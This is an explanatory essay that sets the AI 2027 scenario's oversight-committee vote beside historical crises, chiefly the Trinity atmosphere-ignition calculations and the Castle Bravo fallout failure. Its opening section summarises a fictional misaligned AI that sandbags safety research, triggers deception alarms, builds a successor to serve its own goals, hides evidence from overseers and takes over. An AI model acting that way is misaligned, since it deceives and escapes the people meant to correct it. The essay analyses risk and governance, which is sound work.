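# Past decisions under catastrophic uncertainty and what they suggest about AI

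## What a branch point is and why past crises are compared with it

A branch point is a moment, in a scenario or in history, when one identifiable choice could lead to very different outcomes. Often a few people must make the choice quickly and on unclear evidence, and the result affects everyone else. Some researchers expect companies that build artificial intelligence to face such choices. These companies have made few of them so far, so anyone who wants to know how such a decision might go has to rely on scenarios about the future and past crises in other fields.

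### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes one such choice in detail. It is a fictional scenario that follows an American company called OpenBrain month by month. OpenBrain is a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies of it work at about fifty times human speed.

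Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. They had written goals and rules for it, including honesty, but except on a narrow range of checkable questions, their training method could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. The resulting system likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats the other rules as a nuisance. OpenBrain's staff do not know this, although the reader does.

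The evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is circumstantial. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety-research tasks when random noise disturbs its workings. Noise should make performance worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been holding back. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover when its work gives no reason for them. But such probes raise false alarms, and OpenBrain cannot rule out that all of these are false. Its researchers have also deliberately built misaligned models and found that current methods would not reliably detect or remove bad aims. This makes the odd results harder to dismiss, but it does not show that Agent-4 has bad aims.

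A leak to the press turns the matter into a political crisis, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are passing in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. They say slowing down would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or won a last-minute treaty, and they think both are unlikely. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes a compromise of more safety training, better monitoring, and work at almost full speed.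 The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

According to the summary of AI 2027, the company leaders and senior defence officials on the committee stand to lose a lot of power if they decide to slow the research. This can bias even members who aren't corrupt. If the evidence supports two readings and one would mean giving up power, they will tend to find the other more persuasive than they should. In the story, a few quick fixes make the warning signs go away, and the leadership is easily satisfied. Agent-4 then designs a successor to serve Agent-4's own goals, and by 2030 the AIs have killed almost everyone.

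In the second ending, which begins from roughly the same point, the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way because of public pressure and its own fear of misalignment, and humans keep control. Two of the ten members changing sides would be enough to turn one ending into the other. This is not a finding about committees. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the disastrous ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. They think slowing down is the better of the two choices but do not recommend the path that follows from it. In July 2026 their research group, the AI Futures Project, published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, built around an international slowdown. The disagreement over slowing down has also reached real companies. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier AI company Anthropic, published an essay on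 pacing AI development that called stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. The next day, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* forecast. Its authors regarded 2027 as the single most likely year for AI of this kind, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they revised that figure to about 75 per cent. These grades measure only technological progress. Evidence on whether a real committee would hear the same arguments and split the same way has to come from people who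 have faced something similar.

### Four crises and the uses of analogy

Four cases come up repeatedly. Physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, had to judge whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms, until they understood the hazards. In October 1962 President Kennedy and a small group of advisers had to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, had minutes to judge whether a report of incoming American missiles was real. The last two are near misses, events that could have ended in catastrophe but did not, though some of the stories have been embellished in retelling.

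Three of the four cases involve nuclear weapons, which reflects how prominent the nuclear comparison is in American debate about AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, describes it as the dominant comparison in that debate. In 2024, a commission reporting to Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the following year the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

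Some of the resemblance lies in the arguments people made. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, discusses a 1940 memorandum in which the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that an atomic bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use one. But they added that Germany could be developing the weapon, and that the best response would be to threaten retaliation with the same weapon. OpenBrain's executives reason in much the same way about DeepCent. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligent AI is possible, someone will very probably build it, for some of the same reasons. A single case is limited support for that conclusion, because it shows that the argument can persuade intelligent people who see the danger plainly, but not how often such people would resist it.

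Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that many uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be alike. One such use is borrowing concepts. Theorists of nuclear strategy spent decades working out what deterrence and stability mean, and writers on AI can use that vocabulary even to explain how their own case differs. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and money spent on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages a developer to deploy a less mature system sooner. The chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027* is similar, in that extra safety measures secure permission to continue at nearly full speed.

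Past decisions also offer warnings about AI. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that locks in someone else's lead. Ord warns that because Soviet spies obtained Manhattan Project secrets even from Los Alamos, a company should not leave its safety work until the last stretch, counting on secrecy to protect its lead and give it time.

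Finally, comparing AI with past crises can widen the range of proposals people will discuss. Between 1944 and 1951 serious politicians considered plans that would normally have looked naive, including an international monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activity. The plans failed, but they let later writers propose something equally large for AI without seeming foolish.

Hatz's conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because of how the review selected works. It left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and those that made no recommendations, so the 43 it included come mostly from people who already found the comparison worth making. These works show what analogies are useful for when scholars use them, but the review does not examine whether an analogy helps a committee make better decisions under pressure.

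*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, instead compares AI with four technologies. The table gives Vermeer's ratings, with the kind of AI that each technology's history might fit.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
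| Civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of 1975) |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical parts open to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kind of AI it might fit | Dangerous, costly, dependent on hardware that governments can track | Low-risk | Dangerous and easy to build, as a warning against heavy-handed controls | Dangerous and easy to build |

Vermeer concluded that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them." The table is still useful, because AI can move from one column to another. A frontier model needs enormous computing resources, which puts it near the nuclear column. But many models only a generation older are free to download, and a capability that only a few companies can build this year may soon need the methods of the genetic engineering column.

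Vermeer also thought that accounts of AI catastrophe were less detailed and rigorous than those of nuclear war, and that vague risks would not produce agreement. A year later, *AI 2027* supplied much of the detail, but it could not show everyone at once that the danger was real, as Hiroshima had for nuclear weapons.

### Objections to the comparison

The usual objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI is a general-purpose technology in private hands. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They add that no line separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones in the way that enrichment to bomb grade separates a weapons programme from a power station. For example, a model that helps chemists find drugs could help someone make a nerve agent. They would prefer policymakers to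 look also to aviation, finance, biosecurity and outer space.

A similar commentary, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, adds two more differences between nuclear weapons and AI. First, a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of supplier states can withhold. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which smugglers have reportedly moved to China on a large scale. Second, a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

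Much of this is an argument against copying institutions, such as modelling an international inspectorate for AI on the one for nuclear materials. It is a weaker argument against comparing decisions, because whether chips are as easy to control as uranium has little to do with how ten people weigh an ambiguous warning.

Much of the disagreement over slowing down depends on whether superintelligence would give its first owner a lasting advantage. If AI instead becomes a little more valuable with each improvement, a company that pauses and loses a two-month lead has lost something limited, but if the advantage would last, the same two months might decide everything. AI Frontiers accepts that this could happen but calls superintelligence an unproven idea, while OpenBrain's executives take the advantage for granted. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation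 (CISAC), warns that careless nuclear comparisons encourage this kind of all-or-nothing thinking, which drove some of the worst moments of the arms race.

Private ownership also matters because it changes who decides. Gibbons, otherwise a critic of the nuclear comparison, finds it helpful on this point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier AI company can be similarly alone in deciding to release a model. Missiles kill within the hour, while a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. But in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgement, and many citizens dislike this.

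A harder problem is that each crisis, nuclear or not, happened only once, and nobody can rerun it with the other choice. The best available remedy is to ask the same questions about each one and see which answers recur. *AI 2027* provides a first set of questions.

1. Who decided, and who was left out? Ten people voted. Congress had issued subpoenas and foreign leaders had demanded a pause, but none of them had a say, and the researchers who raised the alarm could only brief the committee.
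2. What was the evidence? Indirect signs, from tools with a history of false alarms. OpenBrain also relied on Agent-4 for its cybersecurity, so the suspect was helping to guard the building.
3. How much time was there? The internal memo circulated in September and the vote came in October. Agent-4 was producing a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so the situation changed while people discussed it.
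4. What happened if nobody acted? Agent-4 stayed in use. Those who wanted to stop it had to win the argument, and those who wanted to continue only had to avoid losing.
5. What did rivals do? DeepCent kept going. In the disastrous ending China later offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American side refuses because it is winning.
6. Could anyone later tell whether the choice was right? That depended on the choice. After the vote to slow down, researchers questioned isolated copies of Agent-4, caught them in contradictory lies and had their proof. After the vote to continue, Agent-4's successor made sure that no evidence of the alarming kind ever reached the committee.

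## The Trinity test and the question of igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

The committee in *AI 2027* had to act on warning signs that nobody knew how to interpret. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could state their danger precisely and had three years to work on it. But they had no measurement of the nuclear reaction that mattered most, and they could test their answer directly only by exploding a bomb.

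### A question in Berkeley and a trip to Michigan

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley, California, to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. They included Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Hans Bethe, an authority on the nuclear reactions that power the stars. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) gives the traditional account, in which the group soon decided that it was feasible and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, and a hydrogen bomb would use that heat to make light nuclei fuse.

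Teller asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If the reaction released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. In a 1991 interview, transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe remembered that the idea caused "great excitement".

Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was a leading expert on how very hot matter loses energy as radiation. They talked at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) gives the danger to the atmosphere as the reason for the trip, while Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development* (1969) gives the prospect of a hydrogen bomb. Both subjects probably came up. Compton later recalled agreeing that only further experiments could confirm that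 the air would not ignite. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), the two men felt that they had to keep working on the bomb in the meantime because Germany might be building one.

In Berkeley, Bethe checked Teller's calculation, found some unjustified assumptions in it and concluded that nitrogen fusion was "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan. Los Alamos National Laboratory now gives a quicker version of the story, in which Bethe went away for an hour and came back with the word "rubbish". Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and would not have bothered to make Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan.

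Bethe was right, but his immediate disbelief was not a reliable test. In 1943 a team at Purdue University measured how readily deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse with each other. The result was so high that, as one of the team recalled of Bethe, "for a time he simply did not believe our results". Measurements at Los Alamos then showed that the two fuse about a hundred times as readily as deuterium does with itself. Chadwick and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted this, because it depends on a coincidence in the energy levels of the nucleus that the two briefly form. A careful person in 1942 had reason to worry about a similar surprise in nitrogen.

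At Los Alamos, Teller had Konopinski work through the problem in detail. The two apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, numbered LA-001, but never published it, and at least one historian of nuclear secrecy has seen only references to it. The surviving account is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, known as LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity bomb test of 16 July 1945. The argument before the test was probably similar, but nobody can check how complete it was.

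### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller began by noting that fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. They lacked much of the data needed to compare the two rates, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

They chose nitrogen because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up in several ways. The authors assumed that every fusion produced a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). This was the most energetic of the reactions that could help keep the air hot.

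Next they needed the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen. They took the full geometrical size, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which amounts to assuming that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so at low energies they rarely get close enough. The authors worked out one version with this effect, using George Gamow's formula for the chance of a nucleus tunnelling through the repulsion, and a harsher one in which the cross section stayed at 2 barns however slowly the nuclei moved. The energy gained was then:

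energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. σ is the cross section, v is the relative speed of two nuclei, and the angle brackets mean an average over the range of speeds at a given temperature. The factor of one half avoids counting each pair of nuclei twice.

Most of the energy loss comes from electrons. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits X-rays known as bremsstrahlung, or "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the heated region. Another pessimistic assumption in the calculation is that the fusion products pass all their energy to other nuclei, and electrons receive it only from those nuclei. This keeps the nuclei hotter than the electrons, which favours further fusion. The electrons settle at the temperature where they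 radiate energy as fast as they receive it, which determines the rate of energy loss for any given temperature of the nuclei.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* calls the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". If the factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out. It was above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. The report calls this decrease "disquieting", in a sentence Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

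The margin of 1.6 against igniting the atmosphere is less thin than it sounds, because it applies to air at 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, so the margin is for air some hundred thousand times hotter than a bomb could make it. It also includes the pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses.

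The heated region would also have to be large. The report estimates that an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres, on average, before giving up its energy. In a much smaller sphere of hot air, the particles would escape and carry away the energy needed to keep the reaction going. Heating a sphere with a 57-metre radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The report assumes that at most 1 per cent would. The Trinity device held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's abstract, which says the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

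They also considered the reaction that Bethe remembered Teller describing, in which two nitrogen nuclei become oxygen and carbon. These heavier fragments stop sooner, so a sphere of only 7 metres would be enough. But the reaction releases less energy, so the safety factor is larger.

Finally, they asked what would happen if an enormous bomb did heat enough air. X-rays leave a small volume without hitting anything, but in a large one many collide with hot electrons on the way out and, on average, take energy from them. This is Compton scattering in reverse. A fireball would therefore lose energy faster as it grew, and the reaction would die out within a few hundred metres. They thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy would escape as radiation, but they expected the same effect to stop the burning.

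"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" states in its abstract that Compton scattering makes a chain reaction in air impossible, but its last page is more cautious. There it calls it "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, while allowing that "some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself in the atmosphere". It adds that even a reaction confined to a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", the paper calls further work "highly desirable".

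This caveat concerns argument error, the chance that a safety argument is itself mistaken, which no safety factor can account for. Much of the caveat soon dropped out of the official record. According to Nautilus, the project's historian David Hawkins wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had assured that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

Teller had been less definite about the Trinity test. In a letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi on 31 October 1945, he wrote that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He said the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier by comparison. But he had helped do the calculation and was writing within four months of the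 test, and his remark fits the closing lines of LA-602.

### Three in a million

The number usually attached to this episode, three in a million, comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world proved greater than that, and that the calculations had come out slightly below it. Compton told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. AI researchers have since named the estimated chance of losing control of advanced AI the "Compton constant", after this story.

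*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found that LA-602 contains neither an estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere nor any result from which someone could derive one. The report compares rates of energy gain and loss, and a ratio of those rates is not a probability, whether it is 1.6 or a million.

Bethe rejected the story outright. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, retold it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a continuing danger. Bethe replied there in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. When asked again through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". These explanations do not fit together very well, since Bethe first attributed the mistake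 to Buck and later to Compton. In the 1991 interview, he also suggested that Compton had never seen the calculations and so had never stopped worrying.

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton would have wanted to correct a published claim that he had gambled with humanity's future and, as far as Kent knows, never did. Nautilus casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. This overlap is a good reason to distrust Buck's article as a record of a conversation, but it also means that some of the words were Compton's own.

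At most, the evidence shows that Compton may have named three in a million as an acceptable risk, long after the event. It does not show that anyone calculated the risk or used a threshold to decide whether to go ahead. A risk of three in a million would not have been small. Kent judges such risks by multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake, which for the world's population in 1945 gives roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

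### Who was told, and the Potsdam timetable

In the film *Oppenheimer*, General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, learns shortly before the test that the chances of destroying the world are "near zero", and replies that zero would be nice. Los Alamos National Laboratory says a version of this conversation really happened, but the conversation it describes is between Teller and Bethe in 1942.

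Groves certainly knew of the idea by the eve of the test, when Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) reports that Groves was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. He would hardly have decided that if he had thought the question was still open. However, no document shows when he first heard of the idea or what the physicists told him about it.

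James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, also knew about the concern that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The flash at Trinity lasted so long that he first thought this had happened. People had been joking about the possibility a few minutes earlier. The question was common knowledge among the scientists who ran the programme, but there is no sign that it reached President Truman or the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, before the test. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that no historical evidence showed the scientists raising it with civilian authorities. Teller's letter to Fermi reached the files of the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, only after the test.

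Hitler did hear about a similar danger. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was not pleased at the thought of ruling "a glowing star". The German project lost support because its scientists doubted that they could deliver a bomb in time, not because of this danger.

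Fear of a German bomb had been the reason for pressing on in 1942, but that reason ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945. By July there was a new reason to hurry, because Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam to discuss the future of Europe and the war against Japan, and he needed to know whether the United States had a working nuclear weapon. Groves ordered the test for 16 July, a date Carr describes as fixed, whatever happened.

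The deadline also affected how the physicists handled the risk of fallout. They had planned to fire at 4 a.m., when few people would be awake to see the flash, but a storm arrived during the night. Rain would have concentrated radioactive debris on the surrounding area, while a long postponement would have left Truman negotiating without knowing whether the bomb worked. The leaders waited for a break in the weather, accepting that more people might see the explosion. At about 4.45 the forecaster predicted conditions that were "possible but not ideal", and they fired the bomb shortly before 5.30, still on the planned date.

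Ignition played no part in these discussions. The staff were far more worried that the bomb would fail, especially after a trial of its explosives two days earlier had seemed to go badly. Bethe worried about the initiator, which starts the chain reaction. Everyone responsible believed that the calculations had settled the question of ignition, so continuing required no new decision. Nothing in the record shows how easily they could have reopened the question if someone had found a mistake in them that week, when the device was already on its tower and Truman was already in Germany.

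### Bridgman's objection and the later checks

The question came up again in early 1946, when the United States Navy was planning nuclear tests in the Pacific, one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, who would win that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about the possibility of igniting the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he objected that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what will happen in conditions far beyond those already known, and that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He also feared a public reaction against science if people learned that physicists had relied on flimsy evidence. Los Alamos passed the letter to Groves on 13 March. The letter may have prompted LA-602, though no known document confirms this, and there is no clear sign that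 it changed the tests.

Two days later the *Bulletin* published an article in which Bethe explained why neither air nor water could burn. A bomb has to heat its own casing and other inert parts, so the material around it stays much cooler than the core. The centres of stars are about twenty times hotter than the air near a bomb, and even there the important nuclear reactions take millions of years. Bethe answered the charge of extrapolating too far by noting that the relevant energies were below those that laboratories normally used, where theory had been dependable. The main danger in such estimates was an unexpected resonance, which had caused the surprise with tritium. Even with the strongest possible resonance, the result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

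Bethe concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins" and that any improved bomb would need a new analysis before its test. This is a strong answer to the physics question, but it does not address Bridgman's other concern about what standard of proof a few experts should have to meet before taking such a risk on everyone's behalf. More than half a century later, Kent found that hardly anyone had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead.

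The measurements that LA-602 had called for came later, from a cyclotron built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to study reactions between nitrogen nuclei. It began work in 1952, the year of the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. Alexander Zucker, who ran the experiments, recalled that for security reasons nobody had told the team directly why the results mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei proved less likely to fuse than Teller and the others had assumed, so the guess made in 1946 had overstated the danger.

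Dudley's 1975 article prompted a further check by computer. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, more than seven times the largest bomb ever tested. The programmers set the nitrogen cross section at high energies to five times the geometrical size. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. Batzel also pointed out that the energy in the air is too thinly spread. Even if every nitrogen nucleus fused, the air and its radiation would settle at under 1.5 thousand electronvolts, several thousand times cooler than the 10 MeV at which LA-602 had found its smallest margin.

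Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published the full analysis in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They worked out the conditions necessary for a self-spreading nuclear explosion and found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain one "under any circumstances". In their calculations, an ocean would ignite only if it contained twenty times as much deuterium as the real sea and was set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

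## Castle Bravo and how far a safety calculation can be trusted

The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere were right. Less than eight years after LA-602, scientists from the same laboratory misjudged a hydrogen bomb test, and their error harmed people living on nearby islands.

### The wrong yield

Castle Bravo was the first test in a series that the United States conducted in the Marshall Islands in 1954. An earlier hydrogen device, Mike, had worked in 1952, but it weighed 80,000 pounds, filled a three-storey building and needed cryogenic cooling. Bravo tested a more compact design with a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, as a step towards a bomb that an aircraft could carry. Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons. On 1 March the device produced 15 megatons, still the largest yield of any American test.

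The usual explanation is that the designers treated the lithium-7 in the fuel as inert, but it supplied extra tritium. Much of the energy comes from fusing deuterium with tritium. The fuel contains no tritium at first, and it forms during the explosion when neutrons split the lithium. Lithium-6 readily absorbs a neutron and breaks into tritium and helium. Lithium-7 needs a faster neutron, but it then releases tritium, helium and a slower neutron, which can split a lithium-6 nucleus. Only 40 per cent of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion*, and the rest was lithium-7.

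Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick, now call this false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They agree that lithium-7 was poorly understood. One of the first papers on the reaction appeared on the day of the test, and its estimate was about a seventh of the modern value, although it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. But when Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and Livermore got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

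Harold Agnew, who worked on the test and later directed Los Alamos, supported the older account. Outsiders also cannot easily check the newer account, because the details of the miscalculation remain classified. Still, calculations by two laboratories using separate codes are probably better evidence than one man's recollection.

### The wrong fallout forecast

In *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue that the unexpected yield was not the main cause of the harm. On 18 February the designers had told the scientists running the test that the yield might reach 15 megatons, a figure that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force based its plans for protecting personnel on the maximum yield.

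The fallout forecast was a worse failure. After Mike, which yielded 10.4 megatons, monitors could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. Some planners inferred that a very large explosion throws most of its debris into the stratosphere, where it stays until it has dispersed and lost much of its radioactivity. The task force did not rely completely on this inference, so it added three safety margins to its Bravo forecast. It counted fallout for twelve hours instead of six, included smaller particles, and widened the predicted area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

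But the forecasters still assumed that the debris would fall from a column about 24 kilometres wide. Bravo exploded on a reef and lifted some ten million tons of pulverised coral into a cloud that spread to about 160 kilometres across. Many of the grains were large enough to fall back within hours.

The planners had also dropped a precaution because Mike had seemed harmless. Before that test, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For the 1954 series, its policy was to avoid evacuations, partly because the earlier fears seemed unrealistic and partly because budgets were tight.

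Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, since a 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud about 70 kilometres wide within ten minutes. Both worked for institutions with a stake in the reputation of the tests, but their conclusion hardly flatters the planners, because it means a correct yield prediction would not have protected the islanders.

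Within five hours, fallout was landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 180 kilometres away. Nobody had warned the islanders. A white powder settled on their houses, food and water, and children played in it, according to Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026). Many people vomited and had burning skin, and some later lost their hair. American forces took two days to evacuate them. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) counts 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen among the evacuees, while Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American testing might account for 55 per cent of all cancers among the 82 people most exposed. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 and left again in 1985, after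 learning that the atoll was still contaminated.

The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, 14 miles outside the official danger area. The United States had drawn that boundary to keep foreign observers away from the tests, so being outside it did not protect the crew from radiation. All 23 crew members developed acute radiation sickness, and one, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind, but the winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, within the normal forecast error.

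### The probability that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites Bravo as a dramatic case of a scientific model failing when the stakes were high. The paper gives the lithium-7 explanation, so its example now looks mistaken, but the fallout forecast would illustrate the point just as well.

They point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the probability without that assumption. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

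P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw at one in a thousand as well. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If further work lowered the calculated risk to one in a trillion, the total would fall by a tenth of one per cent. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would only set the first term to zero.

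The chance of a flaw in this example is a guess with some basis. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Only the more conspicuous errors lead to retraction, so serious flaws are probably more common than that, though Ord and colleagues allow that physics may be more reliable than medicine.

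There is much less evidence for estimating the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flawed argument can still reach the true conclusion that something is safe. Ord and colleagues admit that this probability is the hardest to estimate, yet the second term depends on it as much as on the chance of a flaw.

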